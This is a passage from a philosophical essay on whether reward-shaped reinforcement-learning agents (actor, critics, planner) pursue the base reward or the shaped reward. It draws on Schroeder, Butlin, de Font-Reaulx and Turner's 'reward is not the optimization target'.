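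The planner passes the test. Once its model includes the sealed door, it computes a value of zero for every route and stops preferring D. If the designer opens a new door next to A, it goes to A. The two agents with critics would also stop heading for D, but only after new experience had changed their values. Their behaviour would change in the same way whether they were pursuing the base reward or the shaped reward, so the test can't show which one they were pursuing.

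### Desires as what drives learning

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed a different theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). It defines a desire as "a representational capacity contributing to a reward or punishment signal", as quoted by Neil the Ethical Werewolf (2005), a blogger who attacks the theory. Such a signal can strengthen or weaken an organism's dispositions through reinforcement learning. *In Praise of Desire* (Arpaly and Schroeder, 2014) adds that desires commonly cause impulses to act but don't have to.

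Tan defends the theory with one case of desire without pleasure and another of desire without action. In a 1991 experiment, hospitalized heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get a dose of morphine so small that they rated it worthless. They treated it as a reward although it gave them no pleasure. Galen Strawson's imaginary "Weather Watchers" cannot move, yet they hope for sunshine and dread storms. Tan argues that all cases of reward have only a learning signal in common.

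He then applies the theory to an actor-critic agent that learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its learning signal is the reward it received minus the reward it expected, and a positive signal makes it more likely to repeat its last action. Tan concludes that the agent treats the number it receives as a reward, and so can plausibly have desires. A shaped agent receives R + F, so the theory implies that it wants the shaped reward.

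A two-part critic doesn't change this conclusion, although its estimate of Φ enters the learning signal and cancels the shaping term. On a step from B to C, for example, the shaping term adds 0.16 and the critic's estimate subtracts 0.16. Under a literal reading of Schroeder's definition, the estimate would then be an aversion to the squares the designer marked as promising. It is more plausible to count the estimate as part of what the agent expects, which the signal subtracts from what the agent receives.

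The theory oddly implies that the actor alone and the planner want nothing, because nothing drives learning in either of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the theory allows desires in a creature that can't move or feel. The actor and the planner, by contrast, can act skilfully for years without any desires. A planner could regain its desires if the values it computed were also used to train a policy, as in some game-playing systems, because the base reward would then drive learning.

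Schroeder also explains how a means can become an end. An infant who wants a full stomach learns that its mother's presence tends to come first, and the same learning process can make it want her presence for its own sake. An agent might come to want square D in this way, because D comes just before the goal. But its unshaped twin passes through D too, so this could happen without the potential. If anything, shaping works against it, because it subtracts reward when the agent leaves D to offset what it added when the agent entered.

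Critics doubt that a theory of reinforcement can be a theory of desire. The review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schroeder's argument confuses two senses of "reward". In the ordinary sense, a reward is something deserved or worked for, while in the technical sense it is whatever reinforces behaviour. The objection is especially strong for artificial agents, where "reward" is a programmer's name for a number. *What desires are, and are not* argues that the theory gives neither necessary nor sufficient conditions for desire. It proposes criteria that together are enough for a typical desire, though none is required. By those criteria, the planner may come closest to having a desire, because its base reward guides what it does in new circumstances.

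### What training selected

On selection-based accounts, what a state is for depends on why it exists. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, so pumping blood is their function. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau apply this idea to desires, whose function, on their view, is to bring about what is desired.

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) extends it to trained networks. Learning preserves some features of a network because of their effects, and producing those effects becomes their function. But a system can have a function without having a goal, as a heart does, or a network that labels photographs. Butlin argues that a system has goals only if its training takes account of how its outputs affect its later inputs, and tends to increase some kind of feedback over whole episodes. Reinforcement learning does this by passing credit for a reward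 back to the earlier actions that made it possible. The resulting agent keeps its goal after training stops, because its past learning still explains what it does.

A shaped agent was trained on R + F, so on this account its goal is to collect shaped reward, whether it is an actor alone or has a critic. Training preserved the critic's estimates of V and Φ because they helped predict the shaped reward, so their function is prediction and they have no goals of their own.

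If history matters this much, no probe could determine an agent's goal. Butlin considers a network trained by supervised learning to copy another agent's choices. It may behave exactly like the original, but he denies that it is an agent, because its training never depended on the consequences of its outputs. The language models trained without a critic are a more extreme case, since under the right conditions a model trained with shaping and one trained without it end up with identical weights. On this view, the first would have the goal of collecting shaped reward and the second base reward, though no experiment on the two networks could tell them apart.

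We can avoid this result by asking which part of the feedback made a difference. If every animal in a population gets the same extra food regardless of what it does, the food can't explain why some traits spread and others disappear. Shaping likewise adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy, so only the base reward explains why one policy did better than another over whole episodes. On this version of the account, both language models have the same goal.

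The answer is less clear-cut for actor-critic agents, because shaping terms affect individual updates until the critic becomes accurate. Agents that learned to step into lava early in training did so because of the shaping term. If such a habit persisted, the base reward wouldn't explain it.

Butlin's account also supports two answers about the planner's end. In the 2022 paper he denies that planning is enough for agency, since a program that receives its model from a designer has learned nothing. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model can reasonably be said to act for reasons. If our planner trained on shaped reward and now plans with the base reward, its training history points to the shaped reward as its end, while its reasons for acting point to the base reward.

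| Case | Functional accounts | Reward-based theory | Selection-based accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor alone | A habit, with no clear end | No desires | Shaped reward |
| Fused critic | Base and shaped reward fit equally well | Shaped reward | Shaped reward |
| Two-part critic | Base and shaped reward fit equally well | Shaped reward | Shaped reward |
| Planner | Base reward | No desires, unless its values also drive learning | Shaped reward by its training, base reward by its reasoning |

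If we count only the feedback that made a difference, "shaped reward" in the last column becomes "base reward", apart from any leftover habits. The rows for the two critics are the same, so on all three theories we would learn nothing new about a critic's ends by finding that it represents V and Φ separately, but we would learn something new about an agent's ends by finding that it plans with V or Φ.

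### Is the potential more like a belief?

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". A belief should match the world, while a desire is fulfilled when the world changes to match it.

The critic's Φ looks like a belief by this standard. Training corrects it when it is inaccurate, and the agent never tries to change the world to match it. Φ doesn't motivate anything either. Butlin's May 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, compares the outputs of a Q-network to feelings of motivation. Φ lowers all of those outputs equally, so it doesn't change the differences between them, which the network uses to choose between actions. When the potential is based on distance, Φ can naturally be read as a belief about progress, such as "D is nearly there".

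An arbitrary potential shows that this reading is too narrow. Suppose the designer sets the potential of each grid cell to a random number. An accurate critic has to learn these numbers just as it would learn distances, but they are unrelated to progress. A critic that learned them exactly would be making no mistake, even though they would be mostly false as beliefs about progress.

The critic's Φ can also be read as a forecast of future shaping rewards, a belief that fits both kinds of potential. The shaping rewards still to come from state s add up to −Φ(s), so in a cell with a potential of 0.7 the forecast is −0.7, however far the cell is from the goal. An agent can hold this belief without wanting high potential.

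Tan's discussion of representation supports this reading even for distance. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a state represents whatever most directly explains why relying on it works. Certain cells in a frog's eye respond to small dark objects, but the frog benefits from this only because the objects are usually nutritious flies, so the cells represent food. A distance-based Φ helps the critic because it matches the future shaping reward, and distance matters only because the designer calculated that reward from it. The reading would change if the agent also used the same estimate for another purpose, such as judging how long a journey would take.

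However, the argument also applies to V, because V forecasts base reward and training corrects it in the same way. Expecting reward isn't the same as wanting it, so neither half of a two-part critic is a desire just because of what it predicts.

V can be more than a forecast if the agent acts on it. In the same talk, Butlin describes the value network in the Go program AlphaGo. The network receives no reward during play, but it evaluates possible positions and makes moves that lead to good ones more likely. Some philosophers call a state that both describes and motivates a "besire", though others doubt such states exist. The planner's V might be one, or the planner might desire the base reward and merely believe that certain states lead to it.

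The shaping term F, unlike the potential, has something in common with pleasure. Schroeder holds that pleasure represents an increase in how well a creature's desires are satisfied overall, and with a good potential, F is positive when the agent gets closer to the goal. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) suggests that on such theories language agents could feel pleasure if they represented their own net desire satisfaction, which small design changes could make possible. An ordinary critic doesn't meet this condition because it predicts rewards, not how well the agent's desires are satisfied.

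### Reward as evidence

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, moves the belief-like role from the potential to the reward itself. Signals from the retina help us judge how far away something is, but our judgement is about the object and not the signals. He proposes that reward signals are similarly evidence about "basic value", a hidden quantity that the mind estimates and tries to obtain. He proposes this for natural agents, but his formal model also covers artificial ones.

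In that model, ordinary learning still reaches the right values if each signal is correct on average. Shaping breaks this condition. Suppose basic value in the corridor is the base reward. A step from B to C then has a basic value of 0, but the agent receives a signal of 0.16. Its estimates converge to V − Φ instead of V, although its choices are still right. An agent could therefore have the base reward as its end even though its critic never estimates V correctly.

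To count as such an agent, though, it would have to treat the signal as fallible. De Font-Reaulx compares artificially produced reward to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know how it works. Similarly, an agent that learned about the designer's shaping term could correct its values by adding Φ back. A separate estimate of Φ would make this correction easier. An ordinary critic can make it only through further training.

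De Font-Reaulx also concludes, more radically, that nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop", because every motivational state tracks expected basic value. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask which of the two quantities in a critic is terminal.

### Can the designer's intention settle it?

A shaped agent may not share the purpose its designer gave it. The designer intended the base reward as the task and the shaping term as a hint, so the agent is for earning base reward in the same sense that a corkscrew is for opening bottles, because someone made it for that.

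Two designers might each build the corridor with a different base reward. One rewards the agent for reaching the goal and adds the usual potential. The other thinks of the task as avoiding wrong moves, so she penalizes those and adds the potential that gives the same shaped reward. With the same random seed, the two training runs are identical. If the designers' intentions determined terminal ends, the two agents would have different ends despite having the same weights, experiences and behaviour.

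The training history is more useful when the agent did not train throughout on one fixed sum of the base reward and the shaping term. A critic with separate heads, like SAC-D, receives the base reward as its own signal. A designer might also remove the shaping term late in training, so that the agent finishes on the base reward alone. Or the agent might train with many potentials for the same goal, so that only the base reward stays the same. These facts give some reason to favour the base reward as the terminal end, and they can be found in the training records without a probe.

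### Reward may shape an agent without being what it wants

All of these answers assume that the agent's end is some kind of reward. Alex Turner rejects this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward is what changes a network during training, and that deep reinforcement learning won't generally produce agents that value reward above all else. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained to eat pizza would choose the reward over the pizza. An agent that only wanted to reach the end of the corridor would not be a reward optimizer, and it would want neither R nor F, even though they would explain how it came to have its goal.

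Turner's definition of a reward optimizer depends only on the agent's choices. He points out that such an agent needn't contain an explicit representation of reward. An agent could also accurately forecast every reward and still choose something else over reward. Finding V and Φ in a critic therefore wouldn't show whether its agent was a reward optimizer.

Butlin's talk describes a mechanism that fits Turner's view. In the simplest kind of training, the reward arrives after the network has processed its input and chosen an action. The reward changes the weights for next time but has no effect on the processing that led to it. One exception is algorithm distillation, in which a transformer receives a record of past observations, actions and rewards, and can use the rewards to choose its next action.

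One reply to Turner is that some agents do aim at reward. A planner, for example, aims at reward in a straightforward sense because it searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which learn a policy directly without planning. His argument therefore applies only to the actor, not to the planner.

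Another reply is that "goal" has two meanings. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states, which an agent acts to bring about, from the success metric that guides its learning. People learn as they act, so the two operate together, but an agent that has finished training only acts. Turner and Butlin may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Butlin says his account doesn't describe what it is to have a goal in mind, so shaped reward could be the standard by which an agent's actions succeed or fail even if the agent isn't trying to get it.

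Turner's claim about what agents come to value is also a prediction, and it could be wrong about some agents. If training did produce a reward optimizer, the choice between R and R' would matter again, and the shaped reward would be the stronger candidate for the agent's terminal end because it is the reward the agent actually received.
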